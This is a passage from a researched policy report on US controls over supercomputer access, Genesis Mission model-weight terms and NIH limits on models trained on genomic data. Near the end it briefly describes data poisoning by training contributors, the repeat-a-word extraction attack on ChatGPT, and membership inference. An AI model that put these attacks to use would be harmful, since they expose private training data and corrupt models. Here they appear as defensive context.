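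CILogon takes its list of institutions from InCommon, a federation of mostly American universities that trust one another's logins. InCommon imports universities from eduGAIN, which links similar federations around the world, and the combined list has more than 5,000 institutions. China's federation, CARSI, joined eduGAIN in May 2019, according to its *FAQ*. CARSI reports that by November 2023 it had 722 member universities and institutes, of which 603 were operational. A Chinese university that joined CARSI to read journals online can therefore appear on the ACCESS login page without approval from NSF.

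A person who signs in this way still has to register for an ACCESS account and accept its terms. An eligible American then has to add the account to a project, and the project needs time on a particular machine, with the operator's agreement. Someone could select the National University of Defense Technology from the menu at the first step, but this doesn't prove that anyone from there had an account, belonged to a project or ran a program. Moolenaar's request for records of credentials and computing time suggests that the committee did not have this information. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026), which took the committee's side, described the universities as having "standing access" but conceded that the extent of their access was unclear.

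The menu doesn't show that ACCESS was blameless either. Foreign collaborators were allowed, and the rule against listed institutions was three and a half months old when Moolenaar wrote, so a user from a listed university could have joined a project before the rule took effect without breaking it. ACCESS could probably have shortened the menu, since CILogon offers paying subscribers a custom list of institutions and says it runs its subscription-only group-management software for ACCESS. Removing the listed universities would have been a sensible precaution, but their researchers could still have signed in with a Google account or ORCID, a researcher's identification number, if ACCESS accepted those. It would be more useful to check a user's affiliation when a project leader adds the account.

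Moolenaar argued that remote use might circumvent export controls. This is a fair description of the gap, but it does not mean that anyone broke the law. Running a program on an H100 in Texas does not send the chip abroad or reveal how to make one, and BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns data centres in other countries. For a machine in Texas, NSF's conditions probably do more to exclude a remote user in China than export law does.

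### NSF's response

On 5 May 2026, the House Select Committee on China announced that NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" in ACCESS and immediately closed their accounts (*Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing*, 2026). NSF had also begun to require more disclosure about international collaborators and certification that they have no ties to restricted entities. Universities would verify users more carefully, and NSF would review international users and their affiliations every six months.

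The announcement does not give the number of accounts, and NSF does not appear to have published it. There is also no public information on how much computing time the users consumed, where they worked or what they computed. The universities that run the clusters do not seem to have replied publicly to the letter. The main source on the affair is therefore the committee, which had an interest in showing that its oversight had worked.

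ACCESS's policies support part of that version of events, confirming that ACCESS was closing the accounts of users with restricted associations. They also show that the rule came from NSF's July 2025 notice, six months before Moolenaar wrote. The committee can more plausibly take credit for speeding up enforcement than for the rule. The closures show that the 2025 rules alone had not removed every ineligible user, and that some of the committee's concern was justified. It is not known whether any of those users had run an AI model on an H100.

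The new checks depend heavily on honesty. A project leader can compare a collaborator's stated employer with a list, but may not know about a second job or a new one. A six-monthly review will eventually reveal a change of employer that appears in public records. Until then the user can keep working, and six months is plenty of time to adapt a small AI model.

### The July policy on restricted parties

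On 8 July 2026 NSF announced a forthcoming ban on spending its funds on research in collaboration with organisations on government restricted-party lists, extending to its grants an approach already used for supercomputer accounts. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists, compared with the five that ACCESS used. The lists come from several departments, and the University of California, San Francisco warns its researchers that they have different legal effects. Under the ban, lists that originally restricted investment or telecoms equipment can also restrict who co-authors a paper.

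For as long as the award lasts, the policy also bars senior researchers from holding a position at a listed organisation or receiving research support from one, even outside the NSF project. They and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. NSF planned to start the policy on 1 October 2026, but the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page reported that NSF had begun to incorporate the restrictions before then.

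The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that the certification creates a risk of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. This is a much stronger threat than losing an ACCESS account, and it gives universities a reason to forbid collaborations that the policy may allow, because they cannot always tell whether a foreign institute belongs to a listed parent organization.

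The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes a *Science* magazine report that the policy amounts to a ban on working with nearly all Chinese research institutions. NSF had previously tried to weigh the risks and benefits of each collaboration. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) statement, Moolenaar welcomed the change and complained that most American research universities had not adopted such a rule voluntarily. The Pentagon had adopted a similar ban earlier in the year. Moolenaar's bill, U.S. Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend the ban to all federally funded research awards.

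It is unclear how the July policy applies to computing time. Many ACCESS users have no NSF grant and so never sign the certification that comes with a proposal. ACCESS's own five lists would still apply to them unless it adopted the longer set. A Chinese institute that appears only on one of the additional lists could then be barred from an NSF-funded project but allowed to use an NSF-funded supercomputer.

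### Soviet-bloc scientists and the supercomputers of 1985

NSF had been through a similar dispute 40 years earlier. In early 1985 it announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities. It knew that the White House and the Pentagon were working on a policy for foreign users and decided to act first. According to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, NSF added a contract clause barring citizens of China and of the countries in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, from using the machines.

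The universities refused to sign, arguing that the clause violated academic freedom and that the government had never before restricted a campus computer that did no classified work. NSF replaced the clause with a promise to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. The San Diego centre accepted this, as did a consortium based near Princeton, which reserved the right to withdraw. Cornell and the University of Illinois objected to the new wording too, and NSF dropped it for them.

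The Pentagon thought the restriction was essential. Stephen Bryen, who ran its technology-export controls, said that a country that refuses to sell a computer but lets foreigners use it within its borders has "lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop" (Sanger, 1985, *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*). Moolenaar's argument about the H100s is essentially the same. Intelligence officials worried that visitors would break codes, work on weapons problems, or learn enough to reproduce the machines.

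Officials had another reason, which they kept secret. The United States had persuaded Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers, to sell them abroad on the condition that Soviet-bloc and Chinese citizens could not use them. Japan had already refused about three dozen visas on these grounds. Declassified papers from the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) show that officials worried the arrangement would collapse if American campuses kept giving these citizens access. The papers record that scientists from the restricted countries had already used US supercomputers for "hundreds of hours", which some officials considered enough for significant military work. They do not identify any military work by these scientists.

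The officials considered a complete ban, a ban with exceptions, and supervised use for harmless projects. A complete ban would be simple to administer through visas and would affect few people, but it would cut off ordinary scientific cooperation. Supervision would put the burden on the centres' managers, who would also have to deal with users at remote terminals. NSF told the group that securing the terminals was impractical because there were so many, and suggested protecting the computers through which the terminals connected instead.

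To measure the problem, John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, had the State Department check the names of 700 lead researchers, and it found two Czech citizens. He called it a 1 per cent problem at most. The search would have missed students and visitors working under those 700, so it probably understated the number of foreign users, but no one has published as much about ACCESS.

*APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, in Physics Today, described the safeguards that NSF's director, Erich Bloch, offered in September 1985 in place of a ban. Each user would have a password and an approved purpose. The centres would log the use of each machine by the millisecond and give NSF lists of users, which intelligence agencies could see. Bloch considered break-ins unlikely and was more concerned about misuse by authorized users. He expected colleagues to notice if a Soviet-bloc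 student used far more time than the work required. The American Physical Society opposed any government attempt to decide who could use unclassified academic facilities.

By February 1986 the government had "apparently won", according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another*. The editorial argued that Washington should deny visas to scientists it considered dangerous, rather than admit them and expect universities to act as police. But in April 1988 The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off* reported that NSF had sent the administration draft guidelines that would allow foreign scientists to use the supercomputers.

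The visa argument is much weaker now because a collaborator in Beijing who works through ACCESS never applies for a visa. The project leader and the university do the screening that a consulate might have done. The 2025 rules are narrower than the 1985 clause, which excluded people by citizenship even if they had lived and worked at an American university for years. This may partly explain why the 2025 rules met less public resistance. A State Department official told Physics Today in 1985 that controlling campus machines and leaving commercial ones open "just wouldn't make sense", and the same objection applies today where researchers can rent chips from a cloud company.

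### NAIRR after the pilot

NAIRR is now becoming permanent. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). NSF had invited proposals for an operations centre in September 2025. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the four centres in the 1985 dispute, announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years. It will run NAIRR's operations with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*).

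The money pays for coordination more than for new machines. The centre, which NSF calls the "operational backbone" of NAIRR, will run a national portal, support and train users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply computing time. It will also move suitable functions of the pilot into the permanent system. NSF reports that the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private-sector partners.

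Neither NSF's announcement nor San Diego's sets out new limits on foreign collaborators. The centre will have to decide how to screen them across machines owned by universities, federal laboratories and companies. The NAIRR application site also uses CILogon, so critics could find Chinese universities in its login menu too, unless NAIRR uses a shorter list.

### What a user can take away

Authorized users of these supercomputers can copy their results to their own computers. For an AI project, the results may include the model's weights. Operators could look for weights files, but large downloads are normal in science, and climate and physics simulations produce far more data.

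Closing an account has no effect on model weights the user has already copied off the system, so an eligibility check has to identify an ineligible user before training finishes. The six-monthly reviews may come too late.

Projects often use these computers to produce weights that the team can use elsewhere. The NAIRR pilot's aims included creating open-source foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt. ACCESS expects its users to publish, although a paper need not include the weights. If a team does post its weights for anyone to download, a researcher at China's National University of Defense Technology can get the same file that the team has. Export law will generally no longer cover that file, because it excludes published information.

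Excluding a listed university denies it computing time and the choice of what to train, but it can still use any open models that others train. The exclusion achieves more against users who do not intend to publish. Someone who wanted to simulate a weapon, or adapt a public model for military use, would need the machine and would keep the results private. That person would also have to describe a plausible project, find an American willing to lead it, and file progress reports that hide the real work. ACCESS's ordinary reviews make this deception harder, but they are lightest for the small projects that need only an abstract, and a small allocation can be enough to fine-tune a model.

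## The Genesis Mission agreements of the US Department of Energy

NSF controls who may use its supercomputers but leaves control of the resulting models to the researchers. In 2026 the Department of Energy wrote contract terms for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, that also cover the models and their weights. The terms exclude most foreign organisations from funded projects but allow a team to share its finished model worldwide.

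### The programme

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy leads the mission because it oversees 17 national laboratories, which house some of the world's fastest supercomputers and large stores of scientific data. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. The order gave the department until the end of March 2026 to plan how to protect the data from cyberattack, and until mid-2026 to demonstrate a shared platform of data, computing and AI tools (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

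In December 2025 the department signed memorandums with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025)). In March 2026 it set aside $293 million for research and invited proposals. It received more than 5,000, which Gil called a record for the department in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). At a summit in July it announced 278 awards worth $250 million to teams from 342 institutions, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Most are small first-phase projects, but one on nuclear energy will receive $60 million over three years. Further awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance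 Super Intelligence* (2026)). Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to pay for Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The tax and spending law of July 2025, Public Law 119-21, had already given the department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and begin building models from it. The law also required the department to provide those models to scientists through an "American science cloud", a network of government, university and commercial computing services. The Genesis agreements pass this duty on to the funded teams.

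### The sample agreement

The department published its terms on 2 July 2026 in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*. These are templates, so the signed agreements may differ. An "other transaction" is neither a grant nor a procurement contract, so most of the standard rules for those do not apply automatically and the department can write its own.

Each team signs a main agreement with a patent appendix and a data-rights appendix. The data-rights appendix has an "Open" and a "Proprietary" version. The department either pays for completed milestones or reimburses costs. Within 30 days of the start, the team's members must also sign a project agreement among themselves that divides the rights to what they make.

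### Who may take part

Article 5.1 bars any "Foreign Entity" from receiving an award or subaward, although the department may grant a waiver "in limited circumstances" that the article does not describe. The bar is stricter than the proposed government-wide grant rules, which would let a foreign organisation join as a subcontractor. The definition includes international organisations, so it covers CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the ITER fusion project in France, both of which the department has long supported. A Japanese university would also need a waiver, even though the department and Japan agreed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership on Genesis in June, as Axios reported.

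The two versions of the main agreement define a foreign entity differently. Under the reimbursement version, it is any organisation "not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States". The milestone version counts such an organisation as foreign only if it also has no physical place of business there. A foreign company with an office in Boston might be eligible for one kind of award and not the other. The difference is probably a drafting error.

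Article 5.2 bars the awardee, its parent company and the project team from being owned, controlled or directed by a country of concern at any time during the agreement. These countries are China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, and the department can add or remove countries without the awardee's consent. The article sets no percentage at which a shareholding becomes ownership or control, so a start-up with a small Chinese investor would have to ask whether the stake counts. The start-up must also alert the department immediately if the stake grows.

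Article 5.3 excludes "entities of concern", a term from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The term covers organisations on the Entity List and the Pentagon's 1260H list, which ACCESS also uses, and any others the energy secretary identifies as an unmanageable threat. A separate article bars participants in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a scheme in which a country of concern pays researchers to transfer knowledge or take on undisclosed obligations.

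None of these articles excludes people for being foreign citizens. The agreement defines a "Foreign National" as anyone who is not a US citizen, which is broader than the definition in export law because it includes permanent residents. The term matters mainly at the national laboratories, which apply a separate departmental order on foreign nationals' access.

Under Article 5.5, project leaders must disclose their other funding and foreign connections, and report changes within 15 business days, or in advance if a change involves a country of concern. New leaders need the department's approval before they start. If the department finds a risk, it can remove a person, restrict access to data, withhold or recover a payment, or end the agreement, and the awardee cannot appeal the department's decision on the review. These checks are more continuous than NSF's six-monthly checks on supercomputer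 users, but they also depend on honest disclosure. They concentrate on leaders, and for everyone else the awardee sends the department a list of names once a year.

### Place of work, export law and classification

Article 5.6 requires the team to do all its work in the United States unless the Department of Energy waives the rule in writing. The awardee must impose the same requirement on its subcontractors and is responsible for any breach by them. An earlier version, which the department posted on 31 March, required the awardee to spend 100 per cent of the project's cost in the country. The July text drops the percentage and exempts purchases of supplies and equipment. Neither version mentions remote work or cloud computing, but a training run on rented chips abroad would presumably need a waiver.

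The export-control terms add little to existing law. Article 8.1 makes the awardee responsible for compliance, and Article 8.23 requires any transfer of technology from the project to follow the export rules, which would apply anyway. The terms do add a duty to report violations immediately to the Department of Energy, including those a company might otherwise have handled privately with the Commerce Department.

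Article 8.17 describes the agreement as intended for "unclassified, publicly releasable research", but the department can review the work for classification at any time. If a team thinks something it has produced needs classification, it must submit the material and restrict access to it. The restriction lapses if the department does not answer within 30 days of receiving the material, or 90 days for certain nuclear information. This follows the principle of NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research. The safeguard works better for a paper that a team is about to submit than for a model it has already posted.

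The phrase "publicly releasable" also helps universities claim the fundamental-research exclusion from export controls. A team that chooses the Proprietary appendix may weaken that claim by accepting limits on sharing its results. It could then need deemed-export licences that an Open project would not need.

Article 8.24, the flow-down clause, requires the awardee to pass the terms on foreign participation, security and data rights to subcontractors at every level and to notify the department if one refuses them. The clause does not cover later customers or downloaders unless the awardee writes the terms into a licence.

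### What the terms cover

The agreement defines an "AI Artifact" as any dataset, code, model, prompt, output or related document that the team creates, uses or improves under its project agreement. Models expressly include "architectures, parameters, and weights". Because the definition covers anything the team uses, it includes an existing model that the team downloads as a starting point. The awardee must warrant that, to the best of its knowledge, it has the rights to all AI Artifacts.

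The limits on foreign transfer apply to intellectual property, which the agreement defines as inventions, copyrights and trademarks, and to "Non-Public Data", meaning recorded information that nobody has yet distributed publicly without restrictions. They do not cover AI artifacts as such, but weights almost certainly count as recorded information, and the sample data use agreement describes AI artifacts as a form of data. The limits therefore apply to a weights file until the team publishes it. This closely resembles the published-information exclusion in export law.

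### Who may use and release the weights

Under the Open appendix, the awardee may claim copyright in the model, and the department encourages the awardee to publish. The government receives unlimited rights in everything the team delivers, so it can publish a delivered model itself. The appendix contains no limit on foreign recipients.

The Proprietary appendix lets the awardee mark the model as protected for a number of years that the department approves. During that time the government may share it only with its own contractors and laboratories, under a duty of confidence. Two limits on foreign transfer apply:

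- The awardee may not give non-public data, or rights in it, to an entity with ownership, interest or control linked to a country of concern, unless the department approves. This limit has no end date.
- For two years after the agreement ends, the same rule covers entities linked to any other foreign government or company. The appendix calls this "U.S. First Deployment".

Neither limit sets an ownership threshold. Most large listed American companies have some foreign shareholders, so a literal reading would require approval for sales to many of them, which is almost certainly not intended.

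Both limits exempt a free, non-exclusive licence to the general public, such as an open-source licence. The exemption from the two-year rule mentions both intellectual property and non-public data, while the exemption from the permanent rule mentions only intellectual property. Weights may not be copyrightable, because a training program produces them rather than a person, and courts have not settled the question. If they are not, posting them might not fit the exemption from the permanent rule. The department probably meant to allow it, since the purpose of the exemption would otherwise be unclear.

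A team that works with a national laboratory also signs an "AI Bridge" agreement, which takes one of two forms. The first includes a data use agreement for confidential material. It protects project models for five years by default, repeats the two foreign-transfer limits, and lets the partners choose who deploys the model. If the outside participant deploys it, the laboratory may not distribute non-public artifacts outside the government for two years, except to contractors under a confidentiality agreement. If the laboratory deploys it, the participant may distribute those artifacts only to its own contractors. The second form has no data use agreement. The partners exchange nothing confidential and commit to an open-source licence for the model, including its weights.

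| Terms | Who can release the weights | Limits on foreign recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Open appendix | The awardee, or the government once it has the model | Export law only |
| Proprietary appendix | The awardee; the government once protection ends | Permanent limit for countries of concern, two-year limit for others; public release exempt |
| Laboratory bridge with data use agreement | The partners together, by agreement | The same two limits, with the same exemption |
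| Laboratory bridge without one | The partners, who commit to an open-source licence | Export law, plus any limits in the main agreement |

The template also favours openness in its data plan, which every team must submit before signing. The plan must list the models the team will release as open source and justify any departure from the standard definition of open source. However, the sample schedule of deliverables allows a team to mark a delivered model as protected, and the schedule takes precedence over the data-rights appendix. A university that chose the Open appendix would therefore need to check that its negotiated schedule did not mark its models as protected.

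The patent appendices require any product that embodies an invention from the project, or is made using one, to be manufactured substantially in the United States unless the awardee shows that this is not commercially feasible. If the awardee breaks this rule, the department can take ownership of the invention without compensation. The rule applies to inventions, so it would not normally stop anyone from copying weights, but it could matter a great deal for a battery or an alloy that the team discovers with its model.

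### One model from award to release

Suppose a US university, a start-up in Texas and Oak Ridge National Laboratory win an award to train a model that predicts how reactor steel cracks under radiation. The university wants to add a Canadian laboratory that has useful test records. The Canadian laboratory cannot be a subawardee without a waiver, though the team can use anything it has published. The start-up has a Chinese investor with a small stake, so its lawyers ask the department whether the stake counts as ownership or control.

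The start-up wants to sell the model, so the team chooses the Proprietary appendix and signs a data use agreement to get Oak Ridge's unpublished test results. It then needs a base model to fine-tune. No article in the milestone version covers a base model's nationality, so the team could apparently start from a Chinese open-weight one. It would have to certify that it had reviewed the model and had the rights to use it. The department evidently cares where a model comes from, since it later sought open models with "transparent provenance", but the sample agreement focuses on the partners.

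If a doctoral student goes home to India for the summer and offers to keep running experiments from there, the work needs a waiver because it would be done outside the United States. Oak Ridge also limits remote access to approved people and devices and keeps logs, so it has a fair chance of noticing if the student connects without permission.

When the model is finished, the team delivers it and certifies its rights in the data and software behind it. The team must also provide the model to scientists through the American Science Cloud. The template does not specify whether cloud users can download the weights or only run the model. A start-up with a product to sell would insist that users only be able to run it.

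If a French reactor operator offered to buy the steel model's weights a year after the project ended, the start-up would need the department's approval, because the sale would fall within two years of the project's end. It would need approval to sell to a Chinese utility even ten years later, if the weights were still private. But if the start-up and Oak Ridge released the weights under an open-source licence, both companies could immediately download them for free. The data use agreement requires the partners to test a model before release if it could help with dangerous uses, such as designing pathogens or attacking infrastructure, and lets them withhold a high-risk model. A steel model might pass these tests easily.

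The start-up could also keep the weights on a server in Texas and let the French operator query the model remotely. The transfer limits cover access to non-public data from the project, and an answer computed for a customer a year later is arguably not such data. The data use agreement licenses the participant to deploy the model "within the United States", which applies to the server's location but not necessarily the customer's. Remote access is one of the less settled parts of the agreement, as it was in export law before November 2026.

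If the start-up sells to the French operator without permission, the sale is "immediately null and void". The operator loses its legal right to the weights but still has the file. The department can end an agreement that is still running and use its other remedies for non-compliance. It can also remove the confidentiality markings from the model it holds, which would let it share or publish the model. Doing so would seriously harm a start-up whose product is the model, but it would also spread the weights further.

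### Encouraging open weights

The exemption for public release fits wider US policy. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting the open-weight models then available and recommended monitoring them for risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, making it a federal aim to encourage open models. It argued that start-ups and researchers could use them without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately, and that American open models could become a world standard. It left developers to decide whether to release their models. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips.

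The Department of Energy took up this policy in two steps. In May 2026 Reflection AI, an American company that builds open-weight models, signed a memorandum to supply the national laboratories (Hansen, *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*). The company told Axios that scientific discovery is impossible on a closed model (*Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, 2026). This is an exaggeration by a company with a commercial interest in the claim, since the department has also signed memorandums with the makers of the leading closed models.

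On 7 August, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, its own family of open-weight models. Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will find the computing power and train the model, while the laboratories supply reviewed scientific material, set research tasks and check the results. The model will have about a trillion weights and learn from reconstructed research projects, including old Fortran code, failed runs and conflicting logs.

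In July, Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) promised an open release "later this year" with the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations. The company does not appear to have released the model by early December 2026. Neither the department nor Arcee has named a licence. According to VentureBeat, Arcee released its previous large model, which has 399 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. A similar licence would be the natural choice, but contributors set the terms for their own material, which might complicate using one.

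The department's portal, hosted by Argonne National Laboratory, invites universities, companies, non-profits, national laboratories and other research organisations to contribute. They can offer scientific text and code for the early stages of training, or worked examples, software environments and tests for the later ones. The first deadlines fell on 14 and 25 August, and the department expects new ones every three months. Applicants first send only a description. The Department of Energy (2026) reviews applications in five stages: scientific fit, rights and handling, the readiness of experts and tests, technical integration, and final selection. Selected contributors get early access to the model for evaluation.

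The published call has no equivalent of Article 5.1. It does not exclude foreign organisations or mention ownership, though the department may check both without saying so publicly. The formal terms for contributors could also be stricter than the call.

### Strict entry and open release

Keeping a Canadian university out of a project whose results anyone in Beijing may download makes more sense if the entry rules protect things other than the finished weights. A project partner may see unpublished laboratory data, use government computers and work with people whose knowledge never appears in a paper. It also sees the model months before anyone else. Excluding a hostile partner protects all of this even if the team later publishes everything it is allowed to.

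Entry rules can also protect the model. A contributor of training data can plant examples that make a model behave badly in particular circumstances, and such tampering is hard to detect afterwards. Tampering matters more in an open model that many laboratories will run and adapt. By this reasoning, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which takes material from many sources, needs checks on its contributors at least as much as the funded projects do.

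None of this requires excluding every foreign organisation. The ownership rules, restricted-party lists and disclosure duties in the other articles already deal with China, Russia and similar states. Article 5.1 mostly excludes allies, so it makes more sense as a way to keep federal money and its commercial benefits in the United States. The two-year US-first rule is also commercial. It stops a German company from buying an advantage over American competitors, but allows a public release because that gives no company an exclusive advantage.

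Critics of open release have a stronger case on security. China's military laboratories could download Genesis-Science-1 as easily as American ones. Supporters answer that the Chinese laboratories could get other capable open models anyway. Arcee praises the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and concedes that few strong open models come from the United States. It argues that restrictions "can help at the margins" and that the lasting answer is to build better American models. Arcee profits if the government agrees, but the point that substitutes are available is sound, and the Corson panel made a similar one in 1982.

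The argument weakens as the model becomes more valuable. If Genesis-Science-1 is no better at science than the available Chinese models, releasing it does the United States little harm. If decades of laboratory records make it much better, releasing it gives foreign rivals an advantage they could not easily have built themselves. The department argues that American scientists need the weights too. *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to run a model on their own systems, keep one version for years and adapt it to a specialised field. These are good reasons for laboratories to hold the weights, but they do not by themselves require giving the weights to everyone, since the department could license the file to American institutions alone. The case for wider release has to rest on the benefits to outside scientists and companies, and on the difficulty of keeping a file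 secret once hundreds of institutions have it.

An open release moves the main decision earlier, because the department can then control only what goes into the training. Arcee states that laboratory material will enter the programme only after the department's release review. That review now serves the purpose that a transfer restriction would serve for a private model, and it has to consider whether thousands of individually harmless documents could together teach a model something sensitive. Contributors to the first round of early-stage data had to deliver by 28 August, only two weeks after applications closed.

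## Models trained on protected genomic data at the US National Institutes of Health

The Department of Energy tries to keep sensitive material out of Genesis-Science-1 before training begins. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead lets approved researchers train generative models on confidential human genetic records, but they may not publish or sell the weights, or keep them after the project closes.

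### The data and the agreement

NIH expects researchers to deposit large human genomic datasets produced with its funding so that others can reuse them. Its best-known repository is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links people's DNA to information about their health. Access is controlled, meaning NIH reviews each request before releasing data. Depositors remove names, but a genome identifies a person for life and reveals a good deal about relatives. Some volunteers also agreed only to particular uses, such as research on one disease.

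NIH (2026) set out the application process in a filing to the White House budget office. A senior researcher describes the project and names any collaborators, and an official who can legally bind the university signs the request. A committee of federal employees then decides whether to grant access. Access lasts a year, after which the researcher must renew or close the project. Applicants do not need an NIH grant, so NIH's power over them comes mainly from holding the data.

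Users must accept NIH's Data Use Certification. It forbids them to sell the data or any "Data Derivatives", or to share either with anyone outside the approved request without written permission. When the project closes, they must destroy all copies and derivatives, except for encrypted copies of the minimum data needed to meet record-keeping rules or support published findings. They may not use these copies for new research.

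The agreement defines a Data Derivative as data derived from a controlled dataset, and gives as examples lists of single-letter differences in people's DNA and "imputed" datasets, in which software has filled in letters that the laboratory did not measure. The definition also covers anything else that NIH designates as a derivative, so NIH could add AI models without rewriting the agreement.

### The March 2025 notice

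NIH did so on 28 March 2025, in NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). It declared that generative AI models developed by approved users of controlled-access data, "including model parameters", are Data Derivatives. Researchers may go on developing such models if NIH has approved the use, but until it issues further guidance two limits apply:

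- They may not share the model or its parameters, except with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model or its parameters once the project closes.

A team can ask to renew the project to keep using its model. The notice also reminds researchers that pasting controlled data into a public chatbot breaks the agreement.

NIH strongly encourages users to publish their findings, but a team that describes its model in a journal cannot post the weights with the article. A researcher who moves to another university must first close the project and delete the model, then apply again from the new university. NIH's new application system lets the researcher instead transfer the project to a colleague at the old university, so the model can be kept there.

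The Genesis agreements exempt free public releases from their transfer limits, but NIH has no such exemption. The difference makes sense because the Genesis limits partly protect a commercial advantage, while the NIH limits protect volunteers, who are harmed if their genomes leak whether or not the model is free.

The rule's boundaries are less clear. The notice covers generative models and does not mention models that only classify, such as one that predicts a disease from a DNA sample, although these can also leak information. Geneticists also routinely publish polygenic scores, which are lists of sometimes more than a million numbers used to estimate a person's risk of a disease. These numbers, like model weights, are fitted to people's genomes. It is also unclear whether a team may keep an encrypted copy of a model to support a published result, because the agreement allows this for data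 but the notice bars keeping the model and makes no exception.

### Memorisation

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explains that the restriction exists because generative models may "memorize and leak underlying data". Training rewards a model for predicting its examples accurately. The model can predict common patterns by learning general rules, but sometimes it can predict a rare detail only by storing it. Any two people's DNA is about 99.9 per cent identical, so the details that distinguish a person are often rare details of this kind.

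NIH cites a 2023 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages of its training text. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages word for word with about $200 of queries.

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2025), Dar and colleagues trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray scans, then used a separate neural network to check whether the generated scans were copies of real ones. The generators had memorised about 37 per cent of the patient data, and about 69 per cent of the generated scans were copies. Larger datasets and smaller models reduced the copying, while training for too long increased it. These figures do not carry over to DNA, because scans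 and genomes are very different data and the results depend on how the researchers trained the generators and where they set the threshold for a copy. But they show that the leakage NIH fears can be severe in biomedical models.

A model can also leak private information without reproducing anyone's record. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's DNA profile tests whether the model's output for that profile resembles its output for training data. A close resemblance suggests that the person was in the training data. If the dataset contains only people with schizophrenia, being in it reveals the person's diagnosis.

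In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile needed only a study group's average frequencies of genetic variants to tell whether that person was in the group. NIH had been posting such averages openly and put them behind access controls the same year. It reopened most of them in 2018, after deciding that the risk was low and the scientific benefit considerable. NIH could likewise restrict models at first and open them later, though a large model can store far more about one person than a table of averages can.

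### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a particular person was in the data. If ε is 2, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most about 88 per cent, ignoring δ. If ε is 8, the limit is above 99.9 per cent, which is no real protection in theory, although actual attacks are usually much less successful than the limit allows.

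The usual method caps how far any one example can move the weights at each training step, then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with an ε of 2. Google judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. A larger ε gives a weaker guarantee but reduces accuracy less. *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging* (Ziller et al., 2024) found that even a very large ε could defeat attempts to reconstruct patients' scans, with negligible loss of accuracy.

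Differential privacy is harder to apply to genomes than to text. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), but a volunteer would need one that covers a whole genome of about three billion letters. Relatives weaken the guarantee further, because the limit for a group is ε multiplied by the number of people in it. If ε is 2 for each person, four relatives have a combined ε of 8 for any DNA they share. The noise added during training also hides rare variants first, and these are often what geneticists are looking for.

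### Keeping the model in a secure environment

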